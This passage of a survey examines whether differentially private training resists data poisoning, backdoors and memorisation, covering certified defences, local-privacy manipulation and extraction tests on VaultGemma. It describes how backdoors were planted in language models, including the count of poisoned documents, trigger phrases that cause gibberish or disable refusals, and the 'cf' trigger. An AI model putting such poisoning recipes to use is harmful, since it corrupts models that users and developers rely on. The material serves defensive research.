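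Their results depend on a theorem about several records at once, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* found a mistake in it. DP-SGD picks each batch at random, so a planted record is used in only some steps. If each record has chance q of entering a batch, the chance that at least one of r planted records does is 1 − (1 − q)^r. Liu and colleagues used this larger chance but left the noise level unchanged, as if the planted records together could move the sum of gradients no further than one record can. But r planted records in the same batch can move it r times as far if they all push in the same direction.

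The 2026 paper's appendix repairs the formula by dividing the noise multiplier σ by r, the number of planted records. For 80 records and σ = 3, the setting in Liu and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST comparison, the effective noise falls to 0.0375. The repaired proof is valid but very pessimistic, because it treats every batch that contains any planted record as if it might contain all 80. With batches of 128 drawn from 60,000 pictures, only about 1.3% of batches would contain two or more planted records. The figure of 52.21% therefore has no valid proof, but the true number may not be far below it.

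The paper's main method avoids both errors. It considers every possible number of planted records in a batch and weights each by its probability. It also requires a separate calculation for each division of the changes into additions and removals, so 100 changes require 101 calculations. The paper reports that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method gives better certified accuracy than Liu and colleagues' approach, and that its certificates weaken with more passes through the training data.

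The training settings allow a rough estimate of the size of these certificates. The models trained for eight passes with σ = 3 and batches of 128, and according to the paper, the randomness in such a run behaves almost like Gaussian noise. At each step, a planted record shifts the sum by q on average, in units of the clipping norm, while the noise has a standard deviation of 3. Over T steps, the total shift grows in proportion to T but the noise only in proportion to √T, so each planted record shifts the whole run by about q√T/3 standard deviations. For MNIST, with 60,000 training pictures and about 3,750 steps, this is 0.044 standard deviations per record.

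A label with a probability of 90% is 1.28 standard deviations above the point where it would drop to 50%. Dividing 1.28 by 0.044 gives about 29 changed records. The same calculation gives about 26 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, and about 21 for MNIST if training lasts fifteen passes instead of eight. For the eight-pass MNIST run, a developer who knew only that ε was about 0.14 at δ = 0.00001 could certify only seven changed records with Xie and colleagues' formula. Most of the difference between 29 and seven comes from using what is known about DP-SGD instead of only ε and δ.

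These certificates apply only to the vote of many models. A single privately trained model could still be among the 10% that give another label. Releasing all the models weakens privacy. The certificate uses the ε of one training run, but the privacy losses from 1,000 models trained on the same records add up. Liu and colleagues expect the computation needed to train so many models to limit direct use of their method to systems that are particularly sensitive to attack.

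### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence against attackers who insert or delete a limited number of records. The method trains separate models on separate groups of records and combines their predictions by vote. It provides certificates without adding noise.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) details how a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a record's content into a number, assigns each record to a group. Training must be deterministic, so that the same group always produces the same model. Otherwise, a model's vote could change even though nobody had touched its records. If two labels tie, the method returns whichever comes first in a fixed order.

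Inserting or removing a record changes at most one vote, so it narrows the lead by at most two. If 80 models vote for "stop" and 20 for "speed limit", 29 insertions or removals leave the vote at worst 51 to 49, and the prediction stays the same. Thirty could produce a tie, which "stop" would win only if it came first in the tie-breaking order. Editing a record can do more damage than inserting one, because the edited version may have a different hash value and belong to another group. One edit can therefore change two votes, so the certificate covers only 14 edits.

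The MNIST run of DP-SGD described above would certify an 80% to 20% split against about 19 additions or removals. This does not make deep partition aggregation the better method, because the two methods would not usually produce the same split for the same picture. With 100 groups, each model in deep partition aggregation learns from a hundredth of the data, and models trained on little data agree less often. Deep partition aggregation counts its 100 votes exactly, while a certificate from DP-SGD depends on estimated probabilities and has a small chance of being wrong.

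*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* shows that the two methods are closely related. If we pick one of the 100 groups at random and train a model only on that group, a changed record can affect the result only if its group is picked, which has a probability of 1 in 100. This procedure is differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. With 29 changed records, δ is 0.29, so the probability of "stop" can fall from 0.80 to no less than 0.51 and that of "speed limit" can rise from 0.20 to no more than 0.49, as in the vote count.

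However, a δ of 0.01 would be far too large for privacy. The method resembles the procedure that occasionally publishes a whole row of a dataset. Each of the 100 models can memorise its own group without restriction, and using them together exposes every group. A method can therefore limit tampering well without protecting privacy.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Certifying a picture against 500 insertions requires a lead of more than 1,000 votes, and therefore more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 60 of MNIST's 60,000 pictures on average. Sixty pictures can be enough to learn something useful about handwritten digits, but they are not enough for CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles.

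*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that every defence faces a limit of this kind. If a learner needs n clean records to make accurate predictions, a training set of N records can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a certain rare bird. A learner needs roughly 1,000 pictures to have a good chance of seeing the bird, and a training set of 50,000 contains about fifty pictures of it. If an attacker adds fifty more with a different label, nobody can tell from the data which label is right.

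The paper proves the conjecture in several cases but not in general. If the conjecture is true, deep partition aggregation is close to the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as much as it can from its records. With 50,000 records and a learner that needs 1,000, a defender can train 50 accurate models, and an attacker has to change about 25 of their votes. Improving how models learn from little data would then increase protection more than improving the voting method.

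Later methods have improved the constant factor. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) divide the data into smaller pieces and train each model on several of them, so the models' training sets overlap. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds another round of voting between the two leading labels and reports larger certificates than both earlier methods.

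None of these methods is practical for pretraining a large language model. To certify an answer against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, the answer would have to lead by more than 500 votes, which requires more than 500 models. If the 260 billion tokens that trained the largest model in that study were divided among them, each model would train on only about half a billion tokens.

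### What the proofs leave out

Every guarantee in this section compares a model trained on data with the attacker's changes to one trained without them. None shows that the model trained without the changes is any good. A program that ignores its training data and labels every sign "stop" is perfectly private, and each of its predictions has a certificate against any number of changes. Certified accuracy counts only the certified predictions that are correct, but measuring it requires test pictures with labels that the developer trusts. A new picture has no such label, and the certificate doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

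The developer's only dataset may already be poisoned, in which case p₁ and p₂ come from the poisoned data. The certificate still applies because the inequality holds in both directions. If the attacker changed no more than k records, a prediction certified for k changes is the same one that the original data would have produced. The developer still has to assume a value for k, with no guidance from the mathematics.

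For backdoors, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) must also assume that the trigger would not fool a model trained without poison. A certificate for a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it shows only that clean training data would have led to the same answer for that picture. If the sticker alone would make a clean model read "speed limit", the certificate applies to that wrong answer.

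*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* removes this assumption for small triggers. It adds noise to the test picture as well, and certifies that the prediction stays the same when an attacker changes both the picture and some training records. But the permitted change to the picture is small, with a norm of 0.2 in one experiment on MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of norm 1, so a visible patch like the one in BadNets would be far outside the guarantee.

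The same experiments start from a network that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The proofs treat this network as fixed, and the certificates count only changes to MNIST or CIFAR-10, so poisoning ImageNet would not use up any of the permitted changes.

The theorem about average cost has a similar weakness. It limits the factor by which an attacker can reduce J(clean), but J(clean) may already be low. If a malware detector trained on clean data already misses most samples of a new family, an attacker who wants it to miss that family needs to do little more.

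## Does private training stop poisoning in experiments?

The certificates for DP-SGD in the previous section cover a few dozen changed records at most, so their practical value depends on how many records an attacker needs. In the best measurement for language models, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 250 documents. Proving that a model is protected against that many would require far stronger privacy than developers normally use. In experiments, private training has often resisted more poison than the proofs cover, although researchers disagree about whether privacy is the reason.

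### How many documents an attack needs

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A backdoored model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

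The researchers measured the effect by having each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 planted documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Training the largest models on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect them.

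The same pattern appeared with other backdoors. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same result.

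These experiments do not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### The privacy that 250 documents would require

The simple certificate from the previous section requires p₁ to be greater than e^(2kε) × p₂. For k = 250, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this gives

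ε < ln 9 / 500 ≈ 0.0044

which is more than 200 times smaller than the value of one that practitioners already consider strong.

A privacy unit smaller than a document can make this worse. Souly and colleagues' planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, as in VaultGemma, a document of that length spans two or three units. The attacker then changes 500 to 750 units, and ε has to be below 0.0022 for 500 units or 0.0015 for 750. A developer can avoid this problem by making the whole document the unit.

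Tighter accounting allows a larger ε, though still a very small one. Under the Gaussian approximation in the previous section, a prediction with a probability of 90% survives 250 changes if each one shifts the training run by less than 1.28/250, or about 0.005, standard deviations. With δ = 0.00001, that corresponds to an ε of about 0.013, which is three times the earlier figure.

A larger dataset also helps the defender. If the noise and batch size stay the same, each record's effect over a single pass through the data is inversely proportional to the square root of the dataset's size. A hundred times as much data would let a developer certify about ten times as many records, provided the models agreed as often as before. The attacker's 250 documents, by contrast, were enough at every size Souly and colleagues tried.

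The certificate assumes the worst possible planted records, so only experiments can show how well private training resists real ones.

### Gradient shaping

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, added doctored pictures to Fashion-MNIST and compared their gradients with those of clean pictures. The doctored pictures' gradients were usually longer and pointed in a different direction, although for a backdoor patch both differences faded as the model learned to recognise the patch. The researchers proposed that a defence should reduce these differences, an approach they called gradient shaping, and used DP-SGD to do it.

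They were not trying to protect privacy, and some of their settings gave almost none. One used a noise multiplier of 0.01, which is far too small to hide a record.

The main test used a clean-label attack on one chosen input, the target. The developer retrained an existing model on data that included the altered record. On a dataset of shopping records, one altered record succeeded against 46.6% of targets under ordinary training. Clipping gradients to a norm of 0.1, without noise, reduced this to 9.3%. Clipping to a looser norm of 4 and adding noise with a multiplier of 0.01 reduced it to 9.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, clipping alone reduced the success rate to 1.3%, and clipping with stronger noise reduced it to zero.

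Protecting CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy more. Clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. With a noise multiplier of 0.4, the protection was nearly the same and the model lost 15% of its accuracy. Adding noise can therefore reduce accuracy less than clipping alone, because it can allow a developer to clip less severely.

An attacker who can plant several records is harder to stop. On the shopping data, clipping alone never brought the success rate below 94.7%, though it raised the average number of records a successful attack needed from 1.1 with the loosest clipping to 5.4 with the tightest. Clipping limited the length of each planted gradient, but several in one batch could still add up. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 cut the success rate to 7.1% and raised the average number of records to 27.5, but the model lost three quarters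 of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that gradients shrink as a model learns while DP-SGD's noise stays the same size, so late in training the noise overwhelms the gradients of clean records too.

DP-SGD also did little against one attack meant to make a model generally inaccurate. The model was trained to tell dresses from coats, and the attacker added planted pictures equal to 40% of the clean data. When these were ordinary pictures with flipped labels, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, but adding noise increased the loss. Under a stronger attack, which optimised the planted pictures, the ordinary model lost 17.8% of its accuracy and a clipped model lost 21.7%. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic because its 4,320 planted records were copies of three pictures. Removing duplicates would have stopped almost all of it, whereas clipping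 treats each copy as a separate record.

Private training also gave some protection after it had ended. Hong and colleagues trained a model on clean shopping records with DP-SGD, then retrained it without DP-SGD on poisoned data. An attack using one planted record succeeded against 16.7% of targets, compared with 46.6% for a model never trained privately. With several planted records, the attack still always succeeded, but it needed an average of 3.5 records instead of 1.8.

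### Is privacy responsible?

Jagielski and Oprea (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that clipping makes training robust to poisoning, and that differential privacy benefits from this robustness but does not provide it.

They object first to the usual comparison. The theorem by Ma and colleagues compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data. A developer deciding whether to use private training needs to know how a private model compares with an ordinary one. Jagielski and Oprea therefore measure vulnerability as

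V = (private loss with poison − ordinary loss without poison) / (ordinary loss with poison − ordinary loss without poison)

where each loss is the model's loss on the picture that the attacker wants it to misclassify. A value of 0 means that the defence has undone the attack, and 1 means that the private model does as badly as an undefended one.

The experiments used logistic regression with a random term added to the loss to isolate the effect of privacy. This method doesn't clip gradients, and it becomes ordinary training as ε grows. For each target picture, the attacker replaced five training records with mislabeled copies of that picture. One dataset contained the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and the other artificial points.

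| Privacy | Median V, MNIST | Median V, artificial data | Private accuracy, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 97.2% |
| ε = 1 | 16.5 | 2.0 | 94.9% |
| ε = 0.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 91.4% |

On both datasets, stronger privacy made the result worse. But V's numerator includes both the attack's effect and any damage the noise does by itself. Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 0.1 on the target without poison and 0.3 with it, while a private model has losses of 1.0 and 1.1. The attack adds 0.2 to the ordinary model's loss and only 0.1 to the private model's, but V is (1.1 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 because the noise had already raised the private model's loss to 1.0.

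Jagielski and Oprea accept this but consider the overall result more important, since the picture is still misclassified whatever the cause. They also found that poisoning tended to most affect the pictures that private models most often got wrong anyway, with a correlation of −0.83 on MNIST between the poisoning error and the private models' accuracy. An unusual record has few similar records to support it, so either noise or a few false labels can easily change the model's prediction for it.

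Another test used clipping without noise. With a clipping norm of 0.2, the model was less vulnerable than an ordinary one in 60% of cases, and accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.7%. With norms of 0.1 and 0.4, it was less vulnerable in 45% and 50% of cases. These results are better than those for the noisy loss, where private models were almost always more vulnerable. They are still modest evidence for clipping, because the test used only 20 target pictures and the best setting helped with about 12.

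The experiment also adds noise through a random term in the loss but tests clipping in stochastic gradient descent, so it cannot show what noise would add to clipping within DP-SGD. Hong and colleagues did compare clipping alone with clipping plus noise. For flipped labels, noise added nothing useful, and for a single planted record, clipping gave most of the protection. Both results support Jagielski and Oprea. With several planted records, however, noise stopped attacks that clipping could not, but it reduced accuracy by more than most developers would accept. Jagielski and Oprea also cite experiments in federated learning in which noise gave protection beyond that of clipping, and suggest that noise may change how neural networks learn in ways that the privacy guarantee does not explain.

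Extraction was harder to prevent with clipping alone. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), clipping did not consistently stop the models from reproducing planted text that appeared many times, but no extraction in the test succeeded under DP-SGD at ε = 5.

Poisoning attacks can also be used to measure how much privacy DP-SGD gives in practice, as Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) did in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. If a planted record visibly changes the model, an observer can tell that the record was in the training data.

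### Mixing the records instead

DP-SGD with very little noise can fail against a stronger attack. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) tested DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 against gradient matching. In this attack, the attacker slightly alters up to 1% of the training pictures so that their gradients push the model towards a chosen mistake. With a noise level of 0.01, the attack succeeded 86% of the time.

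Their alternative, mixup, trains the model on averages of several pictures, with the labels averaged in the same way, which dilutes each planted picture. Averaging four pictures at a time reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but the rate rose to 55% when the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it.

Adding random noise to the averaged pictures makes the method differentially private. Borgnia and colleagues prove that averaging k pictures makes the guarantee at least k times stronger than noise alone, but noise alone gives a weak guarantee. With four pictures in each average, a noise scale of 16/255 and 50,000 averaged pictures, their formula still gives an ε of about 210. The formula also assumes that the pixel values of any two pictures differ by no more than 1 in total, which is not true of ordinary photographs. Here too, the protection seen in tests cannot come from the formal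 guarantee.

### Tests on a language model

The experiments from 2020 and 2021 used small models, mostly for classifying pictures. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested DP-SGD on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to classify 67,349 short texts from film reviews as positive or negative, training only a small set of added parameters. The attacker inserted a trigger, the meaningless word "cf", at a random place in some of the texts and gave all of those texts the same label. The table shows how often the trigger produced that label in new texts.

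| Planted records | Share of data | Ordinary training | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 1% | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost completely stopped an attack that used 67 poisoned records and nearly always worked against ordinary training. It stopped about half of the attempts with 673 records and was useless against attacks with 3,367. Accuracy on clean texts was about 96% with ordinary training, 94% at ε = 8, and 88% to 90% at ε = 1.

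Waheed and colleagues link this pattern to the theorem by Ma and colleagues, under which protection weakens as the number of planted records grows. The theorem correctly predicts that direction, but it cannot explain the size of the effects. With 67 changed records at ε = 1, it allows the attacker to divide the average cost by e^67, or about 10^29. This guarantees practically no protection, yet the attack succeeded only 2% of the time. The theorem also implies that lowering ε from 8 to 1 should let a model withstand eight times as many records, but in the experiment this changed the success rate with 673 records by less than five percentage points.

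The results differ little between the two values of ε, which fits Jagielski and Oprea's view that clipping provides most of the protection. Waheed and colleagues did not train a model with clipping and no noise, so their results cannot show whether this view is right. If it is, a developer who cares only about poisoning could leave out the noise and perhaps keep more accuracy. Even at ε = 8, though, private training stopped 67 planted records and lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

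The attack was also simple, and the attacker did not adapt it to private training. The obvious adaptation is to plant more records, and the last row of the table shows that this works. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents, which is between the 67 records that DP-SGD stopped and the 673 that it only half stopped. But they planted them in pretraining data, and the model, the task and the amount of clean data were all different, so the film-review results do not show how well private pretraining would work against them.

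### When contributors add the noise

In the cases so far, the developer held the records and added the noise. In some systems, each contributor does part of this work. In federated learning, for example, *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) found that malicious users who added the required noise planted weaker backdoors than those who skipped it, but were harder for existing defences to detect.

Local differential privacy goes further by having each person's device randomise their answer before sending it, so the collector never sees the true one. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) reports that Google has used this method to learn which homepages people set in Chrome, and Apple to find popular emojis. The method protects people from the collector, but it also lets any contributor send a false report instead of an honestly randomised one.

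Suppose a company asks a million users whether their homepage is A or B. None of the honest users has A as their homepage, but an attacker who wants A to look popular controls 10,000 of the accounts, or 1%. At ε = 0.1, an honest user's device reports the true answer with probability 52.5% and the false one with probability 47.5%. The 990,000 honest users therefore send about 470,270 false reports of A.

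The company knows these probabilities and corrects for them. It takes the share of reports that name A, subtracts 47.5%, and divides by 5%, the difference between the two probabilities, which multiplies every deviation by 20. If the attacker's accounts claim to use A but randomise their answers honestly, about 5,250 of them report A, and the company correctly concludes that 1% of accounts claim to use it. But if all 10,000 skip the randomisation and report A, the total number of A reports rises to about 480,270 and the company's estimate rises to 10.5%.

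At ε = 1, the company has less noise to correct, so the same attack produces an estimate of only 1.6%. Cao and colleagues prove that, for three standard protocols, stronger privacy always gives a larger gain to an attacker who sends optimised reports. With a million users and ε = 0.1, random error is typically about one percentage point, a tenth of the attacker's gain, so it does not hide the effect.

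Cheu, Smith and Ullman's *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that no protocol can remove this vulnerability to manipulation, at least when each user sends a single report without further exchanges. Privacy requires each report to depend only slightly on the true answer, so even a large change in people's answers changes the reports only slightly. The collector therefore has to treat small changes in the reports as evidence of large changes in the answers, and an attacker can easily imitate those small changes. If m of n users are malicious, they can shift an average by about m/n by lying about their inputs, and by about m/(εn) if they choose their reports freely.

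Attacks do more damage when there are many possible answers. When the task is to estimate the frequencies of d different words, Cheu and colleagues find that a fraction of about ε/√d of the users can make the estimates useless. At ε = 1 and with 10,000 words, that is about 1% of users. Their limit of m/(εn) also applies to averages of gradients, so training a model on gradients that users have already randomised has the same weakness. DP-SGD avoids it because an attacker can submit only records, while the developer clips the gradients and adds the noise.

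In experiments by Cao and colleagues, fake accounts making up 5% of all users pushed ten randomly chosen items into the estimated top 15 on each of three datasets. At the prices they cite, a phone-verified Google account cost between 3 and 50 US cents. To counter this, the collector can look for suspicious reports or rescale the estimates so that they add up to 100%. Detecting fake users reduced the attacker's gain to almost nothing under one protocol, but under another, the attacker still raised the combined share of ten items by 43 percentage points when the collector used both defenses.

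Both detection and attacks have since improved. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified fake users much more reliably than earlier methods, typically scoring 0.8 instead of 0.3 on a scale that combines missed attackers and false alarms. They also designed an attack in which the fake reports vary in the same way as honest ones. Their defence against it usually detects the attack but not which users are responsible.

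Some newer protocols limit the damage without identifying the attackers. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that, in tests at ε = 1 with up to 10% of users under attack, error rose quickly for one existing protocol but slowly for the proposed method.

In another approach, users no longer randomise their own data. A shuffler, a server that mixes the reports so that the collector cannot link them to people, does not solve the problem if users still add their own noise. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) describes a design with trusted processors in which fake users can only lie about their inputs. In the homepage example, that would reduce the attacker's gain from 10.5 percentage points to one.

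## Does differential privacy stop memorisation?

Differentially private training should also keep a model from memorising an honest record and repeating it later. The proof and the tests both support this for text that occurs once in the training data. Neither gives much assurance about text that occurs many times, and a lot of text on the web is copied.

### Measuring memorisation

In the simplest membership inference attack, the attacker computes the model's loss on a record and concludes that the record was in the training set if the loss is low. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so better attacks compare this loss with other models' losses on the same record. One of the strongest, LiRA, uses many reference models, some trained with the record and some without it. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that LiRA beats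 a rival method when the attacker has enough reference models.

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of training records it correctly identifies. Its false-positive rate is the share of other records it wrongly identifies as training records. Researchers usually report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, because an attack that raises too many false alarms is of little use. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel used a false-positive rate of 0.1% in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022). Only about one in 1,000 of the 100-character strings their model generated was a copy of training text, so at a higher rate the false alarms would have far outnumbered the copies.

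Extraction is a more serious failure, because the attacker gets the text itself. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable if the model produces it word for word when prompted with the text that came just before it in the training data, choosing the most likely next token at every step. If the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. A common version of the test uses a prompt of 50 tokens and checks whether the model reproduces the next 50, which is about 25 words in that paper's data.

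This test finds only part of what a model has stored. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test passages from a model with six billion parameters when they gave it 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450 tokens. They deliberately included many repeated passages in their test set, so these percentages don't apply to the whole training set.

The two measures can also give different results. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* tested a membership score that separated training records from other records almost perfectly in some models, but was little better than chance at predicting which planted secrets the models would output.

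### A limit on membership inference

The definition of differential privacy directly limits membership inference. Take one record and any attack on the finished model. Some of the models that training could produce would lead the attacker to answer "yes, this record was in the training set". Call the set of those models S. If the record was absent, the probability that training produces a model in S is the attack's false-positive rate for that record. If the record was present, the same probability is the true-positive rate. Putting both into the definition gives

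true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

When ε is 2, δ is negligible and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 7.39 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%.

The same inequality limits how certain an attacker can become. After a "yes", an attacker who initially thought there was a 0.1% chance that the record was used can raise this to at most about 0.73%, and one who started at 50% can reach at most 88%.

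Without private training, Kandpal and colleagues' best attack had a true-positive rate of about 10% for strings that occurred once in the training data and up to 60% for strings that occurred many times. These rates are only loosely comparable with 0.74%, because they tested short strings that the model itself had generated. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that standard measures against overfitting, or starting from a pretrained model, remove much of LiRA's advantage against non-private models without reducing accuracy. Unlike these measures, the formal limit also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

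### VaultGemma's guarantee and test

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the 13-trillion-token dataset used for Gemma 2. The technical report, *VaultGemma*, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The proof compares the real training data with the same data with one sequence blanked out.

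Suppose one sequence contains a phone number of ten random digits that appears nowhere else. A model trained without that sequence has a one in ten billion chance of completing the number correctly. For a model trained with it, the guarantee limits the chance to about one in 1.2 billion.

Google also tested whether the model would reproduce its training data. It took about a million samples from across the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens of each, and compared the output with the next 50. It counted exact matches and continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. VaultGemma produced neither, while every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation.

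If these were simple random samples, finding no match in a million would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about three in a million. The training set has roughly 13 billion sequences, so as many as 38,000 could still be extractable. A random sample is also a poor way to find such sequences. Carlini and colleagues point out that heavily repeated passages make up so little of a dataset that a uniform sample of 50,000 may contain hardly any, so they selected passages by how often each occurred.

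### Seven copies of one document

Google sampled its training documents from many sources and gave some sources more weight. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The report states that each copy of a repeated sequence counts as a separate privacy unit. The ε of 2 therefore covers the use of one sequence in several batches, but not a second copy of it.

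Group privacy multiplies ε by the number of copies, so seven copies raise it from 2 to 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million. The table shows how much of the guarantee remains at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and for the ten random digits.

| Copies | ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest chance of completing the ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% | 1 in 157 million |
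| 3 | 6 | 40% | 1 in 21 million |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 7 | 14 | 99.9999% | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 20 | above 99.9999% | 1 in 18 |
| 13 | 26 | no limit | no limit |

With seven copies, the guarantee no longer usefully limits what can be inferred about membership. It still gives some protection to a truly random secret, but not at thirteen copies, where δ exceeds 1. Two websites carrying the same page would produce fourteen copies if Google sampled each version seven times. Most private facts are also much easier to guess than ten random digits. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of completing a street address it had never seen, five copies in the training data would be enough that the guarantee no longer limited the model's chance of completing it.

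Long documents have a similar problem even without copies, because each one spans several units. Tighter accounting could prove a stronger guarantee for repeated sequences than the table shows, but the technical report gives a guarantee only for single sequences.

### A test on repeated passages

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on text that a random sample would mostly miss. They started with a public benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, an open 825-gigabyte text collection, and kept the 14,460 that VaultGemma's tokeniser could represent properly. Each passage is 100 tokens long and occurs at least five times in the Pile, where its first half is always followed by the same text. The benchmark excludes passages whose second half merely repeats a few tokens or already appears in the first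 half.

| Model | Parameters | Exact continuation | Up to 10% different |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the passages exactly. When the researchers allowed five attempts at each passage, with some randomness in the output, its share of exact completions rose to 9.8%, compared with 13.6% for Gemma 2. VaultGemma's share fell to 4.3% when it had to produce 75 tokens instead of 50.

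These results are consistent with the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. A passage with five copies in the Pile may have had many more in VaultGemma's much larger training set, and thirteen copies are enough to remove the guarantee. The results are also consistent with Google's test, which used random samples, most of which probably occurred only once.

Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts containing common first names, such as "Email address of Sarah is". Two answers contained details that they matched to a real person through a web search. They do not treat this as proof of memorisation, because they had no access to the training data. A public employee's contact details may also appear on many pages.

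### Completing text the model never saw

The 7.6% is also hard to interpret because nobody outside Google can check how many of the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, or how often each occurred. A correct continuation does not prove that the model trained on a passage, because a model can sometimes complete text that was never in its training data.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this with a 1.6-billion-parameter model that could complete 151,598 passages of 50 tokens when given the first 25 tokens of each. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them. When they deleted all text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the retrained model completed about 1%.

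Most of the passages the model could still complete after the weaker deletion had near-copies elsewhere in the data. After the stricter deletion, the remaining passages were more often simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model and found that many of the passages a model can complete are software licences and other boilerplate.

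Carlini and colleagues measured this effect on the Pile by giving their prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the test passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the Pile. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Diwan and colleagues used selection rules that would exclude some of these, but did not test a model known never to have seen the passages.

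Without that comparison, it's unclear how much memorisation differential privacy prevented. If, for example, any competent model could complete 5% of the passages, the memorised share would be 2.6% for VaultGemma and 5.9% for Gemma 2, a reduction of more than half instead of 30%. Gemma 2 also has twice as many parameters, and larger models memorise more. However, at least some of VaultGemma's 7.6% must be real memorisation, because one of the continuations was the second half of a hash, a long string of characters with no pattern to guess from.

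### Removing the copies

Repeated text weakens the guarantee of differential privacy, so a developer can remove duplicates before training. Duplicates are also the main source of leaks in models trained without differential privacy. Kandpal and colleagues found that models generated a string that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a string that appeared once.

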